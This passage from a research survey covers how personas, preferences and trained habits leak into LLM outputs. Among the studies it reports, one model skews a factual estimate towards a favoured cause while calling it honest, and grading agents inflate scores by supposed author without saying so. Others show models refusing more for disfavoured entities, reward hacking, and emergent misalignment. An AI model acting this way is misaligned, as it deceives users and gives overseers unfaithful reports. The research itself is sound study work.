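Researchers can directly count the errors a persona adds when questions have known answers. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had judges decide whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The judges saw the right answer and were told to compare only the final answers. Six system prompts each added a persona. The lenient persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, and the strict persona was a highly critical academic reviewer who penalises missing steps. Each of these two contradicts the instruction to compare only final answers, so a judge cannot fully follow both the persona and the task.

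With the lenient persona, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points, from 86.79% to 76.59%, and Qwen3-14B's fell by 0.11 points, from 89.51% to 89.40%. Each accuracy figure covers 64,824 judgments, so even fairly small differences are unlikely to be sampling noise.

The researchers think that the weaker judge accepted wrong answers because it began grading whether an attempt was reasonable. The solutions came from two models that were right 82.3% and 63.3% of the time, so about 27% of all solutions were wrong. If the judge's 10.2-point loss of accuracy came entirely from accepting wrong solutions, it accepted an additional 37% or so of them. By the formula above, that would shrink the measured gap between the two models by about 7 points, from a true gap of 19. The better model would still score higher, but it might no longer be distinguishable from a close competitor.

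These results come from judges limited to answers of at most ten tokens. When the judges could reason at length first, LLaMA-3.1-8B dropped only 2.4 points with the lenient persona and 5.4 with the strict one. The largest drop in the study also occurred with reasoning, when the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini from 87.61% to 75.70%. Phi-4, a larger model in the same family, lost at most 1.3 points. The researchers guess that reasoning gives a weak judge more opportunity to abandon a correct verdict, but the personas affected Qwen3-4B less with reasoning than without.

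Laddha and colleagues measure robustness as the gap between a judge's scores with its best and worst personas, which leaves out its score without a persona. This can understate the effect of personas when they all shift the score in the same direction. In the quick setting, Qwen3-4B's scores with the six personas were within 1.39 points of each other, but all six were higher than its score without a persona, by up to 2.18 points.

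### Judging on behalf of a group

Some researchers give a judge a demographic profile to estimate how a group of people would rate a text. The persona is relevant to this task, and the researchers test whether it moves the judge's ratings towards the group's real ones. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. It compared each model's probabilities over a five-point scale with the ratings that annotators from the group gave. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when more of the model's probability would have to move, or move further along the scale, to match the annotators' ratings.

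Even without a profile, every instruction-tuned judge was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closer to college-educated annotators than to less educated ones. So the neutral baseline still works for measuring what a persona changes, but it doesn't represent the average reader.

Adding a profile had almost no effect on instruction-tuned judges on average, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Adding a Black profile, which was meant to make the judge represent Black annotators, instead lowered its match with them by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

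The profiles shifted the judges' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, too far or in the wrong direction. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but a Black person's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by 0.003, but a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, but an Asian person's profile raised the judges' politeness ratings by 0.029.

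A demographic profile mostly raised the ratings, whichever group it described. On offensiveness, the more it raised a judge's ratings, the further the judge moved from the group (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the judges had started too low, averaging 0.38 against the human annotators' 0.58, so raising the ratings usually improved the match. A profile therefore seems to act much like the strict and lenient personas, in that it shifts ratings overall, and whether this helps depends on where the judge started. In the models before instruction tuning, profiles improved the match for every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning is a source of the problem.

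### What a judge perceives and what it weighs

When two judges prefer different answers, they may see different things in the answers or care about different things. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated the two. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which was better overall. They also asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. For each judge, they then fitted the weights $w$ that best predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgments $d$:

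$$\Pr(\text{prefers A}) = \sigma(b + w \cdot d),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $b$ allows for a general leaning towards A or B.

The judges mostly agreed on how the options compared on individual attributes, even when they chose different winners. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of these comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they didn't. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insightfulness rated plan A more insightful.

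The fitted weights differed between judges (an average correlation of 0.61) but were stable for each judge when Cao and colleagues split the data. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When the researchers kept the attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

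The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement, because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and counts a comparison only if each judge named the same response in both orders, which removes many close calls. Judges that chose different winners also agreed least on the criteria that arguably matter most. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. So a good part of the disagreement about facts comes from judges perceiving the responses differently.

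Cao and colleagues didn't test personas, but their method could be used to do so. A strict persona names the qualities to penalise, so it would probably change the weights and leave most attribute judgments unchanged. In that case, a developer could keep the attribute judgments and set the weights directly. Reweighting wouldn't fix the scores if the persona changed the attribute judgments themselves.

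### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

The fitted weights come from judges without personas, so removing the persona doesn't remove every leaning. In the UK AI Security Institute study *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect their other work. They used five leading models and 72 entities that a user might donate to, but named neither the models nor the entities. For all 2,556 pairs of entities, they asked each model which one had the more positive impact on the world, then turned the answers into a ranking. Asking for a ranking directly gave nearly the same order.

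In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 asked which of two entities to donate to. For all five models, Spearman's correlation between the model's preferences and its advice was between .94 and .98. (Spearman's correlation compares positions in two rankings and also has a maximum of 1.) When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was between .80 and .91.

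These correlations are very high, but they aren't clear evidence of leakage, because "Which does more good?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. A model that answered them differently would be harder to defend. The refusals are more troubling. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations from .57 to .83, and a user who gets a refusal can't know that the model would have answered about a different entity.

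For a task with right answers, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The user said that a correct answer would win a prize for a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred (rank correlations of .55 and .64). A third tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of questions. Another two showed no relationship. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, but not by how much. Even the .64 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%.

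The researchers found no effect of preferences in any model on tasks that required several steps with software tools, but they had enough data to detect only a fairly large effect. Each model made 1,325 attempts at general assistant tasks for its five favourite entities and 1,325 for its five least favourite. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the researchers would not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

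A preference affects advice much more than reading comprehension, partly because it has less effect when the evidence for an answer is strong. Suppose a model's probability of giving an answer is $\sigma(e + p)$, where $e$ is the evidence for that answer and $p$ is a slight preference for it. With no evidence either way, a preference of 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%. With strong evidence, say $e = 4$, the same preference raises it only from 98.2% to 98.9%. The donation prompt gives the model two names and almost no basis for choosing between them, while a BoolQ passage usually settles the answer.

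The other part is that liking a charity gave the model no reason to answer "true" rather than "false" in the BoolQ test. The preference could affect accuracy only by making the model try harder, and there is not much evidence that models work that way. Slama and colleagues add that training for helpfulness may outweigh weak preferences when a user needs a correct answer.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the effort explanation on work without a single right answer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund some outcome if the text won. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Text written with an added plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the tasks did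 leave room for better work. An open-ended task therefore isn't enough for a preference to affect the output; the task must also involve a choice that the preference can decide.

When the sponsor would fund something harmful, however, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written without a sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. Models do seem to write worse for causes they were trained to avoid.

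A model's preferences can also affect its answer to a factual question when the answer is hard to check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above (or below) a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would help the cause. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million would help, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing it as honest.

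In an exploratory test, the same researchers found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so the null result on effort may not hold for every kind of task. They also describe many of the biases they found as small.

Their grading test is the most relevant to scoring pipelines. They gave coding agents a file of responses to grade, with a column naming the model that had supposedly written each one, though a single model had written them all. Every agent gave higher scores to responses attributed to a more capable model, and some also favoured their own company's models. Most of the agents' reports gave no sign that the names had affected the scores. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Deleting the column before grading would have removed it in both.

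## Why a model applies a persona where it is irrelevant

Linnea's biography didn't include the claim that she couldn't program. Opus added it, presumably because few librarians write TypeScript. One explanation of leakage is that the model infers a whole character from a few details and then acts as that character would. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to use whatever text is in its prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

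The two explanations make different predictions. If the model is playing a character, leakage should come with signs that it has adopted the character's identity. If it is using whatever information it has been given, facts about the user or a third person should leak too, even though the model isn't pretending to be either of them. Chen and colleagues' result, in which Henry's koalas affected Michael's favourite food, points towards the second, simpler explanation.

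### Inferring a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) named an idea that others had discussed for several years. In this account, a language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, which it can only do well by modeling the people and fictional characters in that text. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, and the model's answers are roughly what it predicts the Assistant would say. By extension, a persona in a system prompt is further evidence about who is speaking, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about similar people.

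Some odd behaviour fits this explanation well. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that training had encouraged that goal.

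"The Persona Selection Model" leaves open how much its theory explains, and one experiment it reports fits the theory poorly. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in the user's voice. In the message, a coin flip would decide whether the task was to calculate the odds of a dice roll (heads) or write a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the same model before assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

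A fair coin lands on heads half the time whatever the Assistant prefers, so a model faithfully simulating the user's message would not favour heads. The Assistant's preference seems to have affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. However, the task the Assistant dislikes in this example is also dangerous, so the model may instead have learned to avoid harmful text.

If leakage comes from playing a character, a model shouldn't show a persona's values without also taking on its identity. In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of tests that measures values and identity separately. Its adoption score reflects how firmly the model keeps the character's identity, even when asked to step out of the role. Its value drift score mostly reflects how harmful or misaligned the persona makes the model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude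 Haiku 4.5 the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie. They used system prompts, biographical examples and, for GPT-4.1, fine-tuning.

In these tests, value drift seems to require adopting the persona's identity, since no combination produced high drift with low adoption. But many combinations produced high adoption with low drift. When given biographical examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it gave the advice in character. A GPT-4o persona called Spiral scored 0.81 out of 1 for adoption and still refused all 40 harmful requests.

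The absence of value drift in models that hadn't adopted the persona is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the six components of value drift counts only answers given in the persona's voice, so these models can't score on it. The other five concern safety and alignment, so they wouldn't register a persona detail in unrelated work, such as a cat in a code comment. Most combinations also had only eight samples per test, and scores depended heavily on how the questions were worded. One score fell from 0.80 to 0.00 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one.

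### A persona as a direction inside the model

Researchers can also look for the persona in the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the activations for answers written as a pirate differ consistently from those for ordinary answers, that difference is a direction in the space. How far an answer's activations lie along this direction measures how pirate-like the model's internal state is.

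Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, collected such directions for 275 roles in three open models. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, and the researchers averaged the activations from answers in which it had played the part. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default persona:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

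The result, $v$, is the Assistant Axis. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text pushes the model towards its default persona, and subtracting a multiple pushes it away. This technique is called steering.

When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it gave its name as Qwen. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. The model invented the name and the career, as the character explanation predicts. The experiment also suggests that a model can take on a role partially or more fully. Models may differ in how readily they do this, which could explain why Opus wrote disclaimers as Linnea and GPT-5.5 didn't, but these experiments didn't include either model.

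The kind of conversation also affects where a model falls on the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns without a persona prompt, models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell. A technical task might therefore pull a model back towards its default persona even when the system prompt assigns another one. That would limit the assigned persona's effect on code, but Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

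Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated whether different personas share the same internal representation of what they like. They had Gemma 3 27B, with no persona, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and turned its choices into a preference score for each task. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations $x$ that predicts the score:

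$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b.$$

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87.

The researchers then gave the model other personas and applied the same probe without retraining it. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so if the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's preferences. The actual correlation was +0.243. The researchers also trained probes on each of seven personas, including the default. In all 42 pairings, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences better than the correlation between the two personas' preferences would suggest. The probe's direction also affected the model's choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose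 the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six personas. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 5%.

The personas therefore seem to partly share a scale for how much they like something, and a persona prompt changes where tasks fall on that scale. However, when a probe trained on one non-default persona was tested on another, its predictions correlated more with the first persona's preferences (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43). In a larger Qwen model, almost nothing transferred between the default persona and a sadistic one that the researchers created by fine-tuning.

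One of the probe tests closely resembles persona leakage. The prompt included a sentence such as "You adore cheese", and the task was a maths problem about cheese, though adoring cheese gives little reason to want a particular maths problem. Across tasks of this kind, changes in the probe's score closely followed changes in how often the model chose the task (a correlation of 0.86). The same probe picked up the effect of the evil persona, even though a sentence about cheese hardly describes a whole character. These results fit both explanations, since the persona prompt could be creating a character or just supplying context that changes what the model treats as desirable.

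### Using whatever is in the prompt

Stored memories about a user are a more direct test of the simpler explanation, because the model isn't being asked to play anyone. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked assistants questions unrelated to the user's stored interests. A language model scored the answers on whether they avoided unnecessary personal references, with 100 as the best score. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models scored between 25 and 78 with memory, compared with 99.6 to 100 without it, when they had nothing personal to mention.

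Part of the problem is the software that retrieves memories, which returned entries even when hardly any resembled the question. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes the next one. The high attention to memories is consistent with the scores, though it doesn't prove that the memories changed the answers.

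Models often judge correctly that a preference is irrelevant and then use it anyway. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave four open models requests along with several stored preferences. On BenchPreS, a benchmark about which preferences suit a given recipient and task, Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress when it only had to label each one "apply" or "suppress". When it had to write the response instead, its use of those same preferences averaged 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. This counts against defending the character explanation by saying that the default Assistant is itself a character that likes to show how well it knows the user.

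The researchers considered three possible reasons a model applies a preference where it is irrelevant. The model's activations might not represent whether the preference applies, the model might have that information but decide wrongly, or it might decide correctly and then write a response that doesn't match its decision. Linear probes recovered the correct labels for whether a preference applied, even when the model had been told to write a response, so the activations did contain the information. The researchers then asked the model for the labels and the response together. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often gave a wrong label and followed it than gave a correct label and ignored it.

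The labels themselves had also become worse. When Ministral 3 8B only had to label the preferences on BenchPreS, it correctly suppressed 84% of the inapplicable ones. When it also had to write a response, it suppressed 19%. It might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of preference apart, or it might have become more inclined to apply all of them. Jang and colleagues separated these possibilities with a score taken from the model's probabilities just before it writes each label:

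$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress}).$$

Telling the model it would have to write a response next raised the average score by 0.3 to 5.2, depending on the model and dataset, but applicable preferences still outscored inapplicable ones about as often as before. The researchers call this increase "apply bias". Telling the model to write a fixed phrase next instead had little effect or lowered the score, so merely having a second step didn't cause the increase.

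An inapplicable preference with a score of −2 has a 12% chance of being labelled "apply". A shift of about 3, as for Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, would raise the score to 1 and the chance to 73%, even if the model distinguished between preferences as well as before.

If the problem is a constant shift, subtracting it should help. The researchers estimated the shift on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from the scores on the rest. Ministral 3 8B then suppressed 71% of the inapplicable BenchPreS preferences, up from 15%. The benefit to the finished responses could be much smaller. On another benchmark, leakage fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on the 10-point scale for three models and didn't change for Gemma.

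A second remedy requires no access to the model's probabilities. A developer can ask for the labels in a separate call and then put them in the prompt for the response. On BenchPreS, this method gave leakage scores between 1.1 and 3.3, compared with 9.0 to 9.5 when the models wrote the response directly. With the labels, the models used the applicable preferences about as well or better. Leakage on the other two datasets remained between 4.5 and 6.2.

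These results show that leakage doesn't require an assigned character. What happens in ordinary use is less clear, because a model that starts writing straight away may never make anything like an explicit decision. Jang and colleagues expect similar shifts wherever a model has to judge and write in the same prompt, but they didn't test personas assigned to the model.

### The same preference in two situations

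A preference can be on topic and still be the wrong thing to act on. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations that share a stored preference and a user request but differ in circumstances. In one pair, the stored preference is to drink only hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

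When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the ordinary coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts this answer as a failure, although someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice.

The general pattern doesn't depend on this debatable case. In the multiple-choice version, seven of the eight models picked the reply based on the preference in 71% to 79% of the situations where the preference fitted, and in 12% to 23% of those where it didn't. When the models wrote their own answers, all eight used the preference in both situations of a pair 71% to 92% of the time. Both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. These figures leave out pairs in which an answer offered both options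 without choosing, which would sometimes be sensible.

In situations where a remembered preference should have been set aside, six models scored between 65 and 84 out of 100 for using it. With the memory removed, they still scored between 8 and 16 because some answers happened to match the preference. Leakage is the difference between the two scores, which was 56 to 68 points depending on the model.

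A stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%, and gave two appropriate answers in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. As with apply bias, the models did much better at choosing among four replies than at writing their own, though the replies may also have helped by showing them that they could set the preference aside.

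### Expert roles and long conversations

The character explanation better accounts for details that the prompt never mentioned. In one of Ji and colleagues' paired tests, the user asked for code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" turned a generic answer into one that dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data, explained individual predictions to doctors, and warned that giving a lot of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury. A stored preference can leak simply by being repeated, but this role brought in knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. However, the warning about fluids is something a doctor would know, rather than a data scientist, so the role may have worked partly as a general request for expertise.

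The table shows how assigning a role changed the scores of all eight models, in percentage points of each scale. Non-fabrication means avoiding specific claims, such as statistics or citations, that the answer doesn't support.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Non-fabrication | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
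| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

Most models gained expert depth and procedural fidelity (producing complete, usable work such as a plan or a program), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained neither. Losses in non-fabrication were small, and two models improved slightly. The overall decline disappeared after adjustment for length, since longer answers have more room for unsupported details. Only the loss in instruction following was both large and common to every model.

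Neither explanation predicts that loss. Nothing in the roles requires it, and a model that uses everything in its prompt should use the formatting rules too. Ji and colleagues found that the loss was largest for rules about the content of an answer and smaller for rules about its outer structure. Perhaps the role weakens the effect of the other instructions on the answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

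Competition could also explain why personas fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' style and knowledge, and their answers to personality questions became more like the ones they gave without a persona. The conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona instructions were still there. In-character consistency, style and knowledge declined more when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character.

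Both explanations fit this result. Practical requests fill the conversation with text unrelated to the persona, and they also resemble the requests that kept models near the default persona in the Assistant Axis experiments.

The persona's effect on other work is a better way to separate the explanations. If playing the character causes the harm, the harm should fade as the character does. In the interview conversations, the harm did fade on general instructions, where the models started below the baseline and gradually caught up. But on a test of precise rules, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, models with personas remained less accurate than the baseline in most rounds. The scores fluctuated, so this is only weak evidence that a persona instruction can interfere with a task even after the character has largely faded.

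## How a habit trained under one persona spreads to other prompts

Deleting a persona from the prompt removes its direct effect on the next answer, but a habit learned in training is harder to remove because training changes the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. OpenAI had this problem with a habit involving goblins.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic through several generations of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

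GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and included an instruction to use playful language. The published parts of the prompt don't mention any creatures.

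Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. All other traffic produced 97.5% of the responses and 33.3% of the mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI then looked for the cause in its reinforcement learning. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, and training applied it only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, it found that this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This percentage doesn't indicate how much higher the scores were.

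This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere. So OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

The company also describes a feedback loop. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

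In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction began "Never talk about goblins" and made an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

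### What the goblin case establishes

The ratio of 78 measures how concentrated the habit was in Nerdy conversations, and several things could have contributed to it. The Nerdy prompt calls for playfulness, the reward favoured creatures, and people who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games. The leakage is the other third of the mentions, which came from users who hadn't chosen Nerdy. If the former Nerdy conversations had switched to the ordinary rate, retiring the personality would have cut total mentions by about 66% and left the rest unchanged.

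The audit is reasonable evidence that the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with an advantage in 16 of them. If a reward had no connection with creature words, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. However, OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out among others, and comparing several rewards makes it more likely that at least one would show such a result by chance.

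Two rates can grow by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. Suppose that mentions rose from 0.5% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of ordinary ones. Both rates grew tenfold, but the first rose by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.09. The increase in ordinary answers would go unnoticed in most conversations, but it would still add up to many mentions across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

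Transfer of the habit from Nerdy training to all other prompts would explain the parallel growth, but so would some other reward that favoured creatures under every prompt. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a run. Transfer is still more likely, given what the audit found.

How the habit transferred is less certain. The reward could have changed weights that the model also uses without the Nerdy prompt, or the reused answers could have carried the goblins across. An invented example shows how strong the second route could be. If 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary answers mention goblins, and 5% of the reused examples are Nerdy answers, then the share of examples with goblins is

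$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.6\%.$$

That is six times the ordinary rate. If the developer removes the system prompts before reusing the answers, the model learns this higher rate as its normal behaviour. If the prompts are kept, the model could learn to link the goblins to the Nerdy persona. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the prompts, and it gives no figures on how well the fixes worked in later models.

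### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A smaller experiment can isolate the first route, because the researchers control everything the model is trained on. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, while any other persona influences it only under that persona's own prompt. A habit learned in training should therefore spread to every prompt if the training changes the default persona, and otherwise stay with the prompt of the persona that was changed.

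The first experiment tested whether the default behaviour persists under other instructions. With no system prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted no harmful requests before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. A system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests only partly overrode this learned default. The fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt.

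To measure how far a habit spreads, Zhao and colleagues define narrowness. Let $B(s; t)$ be the rate of the behaviour under prompt $s$ in a model trained under prompt $t$, and let $S$ be the set of other test prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. Then

$$\Delta(t) = B(t; t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s; t).$$

If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in an average of 5% under the other prompts, the narrowness is 55 percentage points. A low value means the habit spread only if the model learned it in the first place, because a model that mentions goblins 3% of the time under every prompt also has a narrowness of zero.

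The researchers trained models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Each behaviour had 15 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately with each prompt, producing 120 models.

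Before any of this training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They gave the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the average with no added system prompt, taken over a band of middle layers. This measure differs from the Assistant Axis but also relies on the idea that a persona has a location in the model's activations.

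Prompts further from the default produced narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract has this backwards and says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default.)

This result is weaker than the number of models suggests. All four behaviours use much the same small set of prompts, so the 120 models aren't independent tests of whether distance matters. The rank correlations are also lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, which suggests that a few extreme prompts contribute a good deal to the result. One of the prompts is a string of random text. Zhao and colleagues use distance to judge which of several prompts will better confine a habit, not to predict how far a habit will spread. Both models are also tiny compared with commercial assistants.

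### Why "You are a helpful assistant" spreads a habit so widely

In these experiments, "You are a helpful assistant", which many developers use as a neutral training prompt, was one of the prompts that spread habits most widely. Llama-3.1-8B, trained under it to mention goblins, did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. For reward hacking, the rates were 87.9% and 87.1%. The prompt describes what the model already is by default, so the model has almost nothing distinctive to associate with the habit during training.

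Zhao and colleagues looked for this difference inside the models with activation patching. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at certain tokens with those of the original model and checked whether the habit weakened. If it did, those tokens had carried part of the habit.

They separately patched the system prompt, which changes from one context to another, and the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. When a goblin habit was narrow, patching the system prompt removed much of it and patching the turn marker did little. The model trained as a "helpful assistant" showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the turn marker mattered more in most models, and patching it at a single layer lowered the helpful assistant's rate from 72% to 46%.

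A habit trained under one persona may spread to other prompts because the model has attached it to the start of its own turn rather than to the words of the system prompt. The habit would then appear whenever the model answers, even when those words are absent.

Behaviour trained under a distinctive prompt can still spread to other prompts. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too (emergent misalignment). When every training example had the system prompt "The session number is 849172", the model gave harmful answers to 57.1% of general questions with that prompt and 48.8% with other prompts. The behaviour spread less when the training prompt told the model that it was a homunculus, with rates of 67.0% under that prompt and 27.7% under others. The model may have associated the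 behaviour more strongly with a character than with a number.

### Earlier training makes later habits spread

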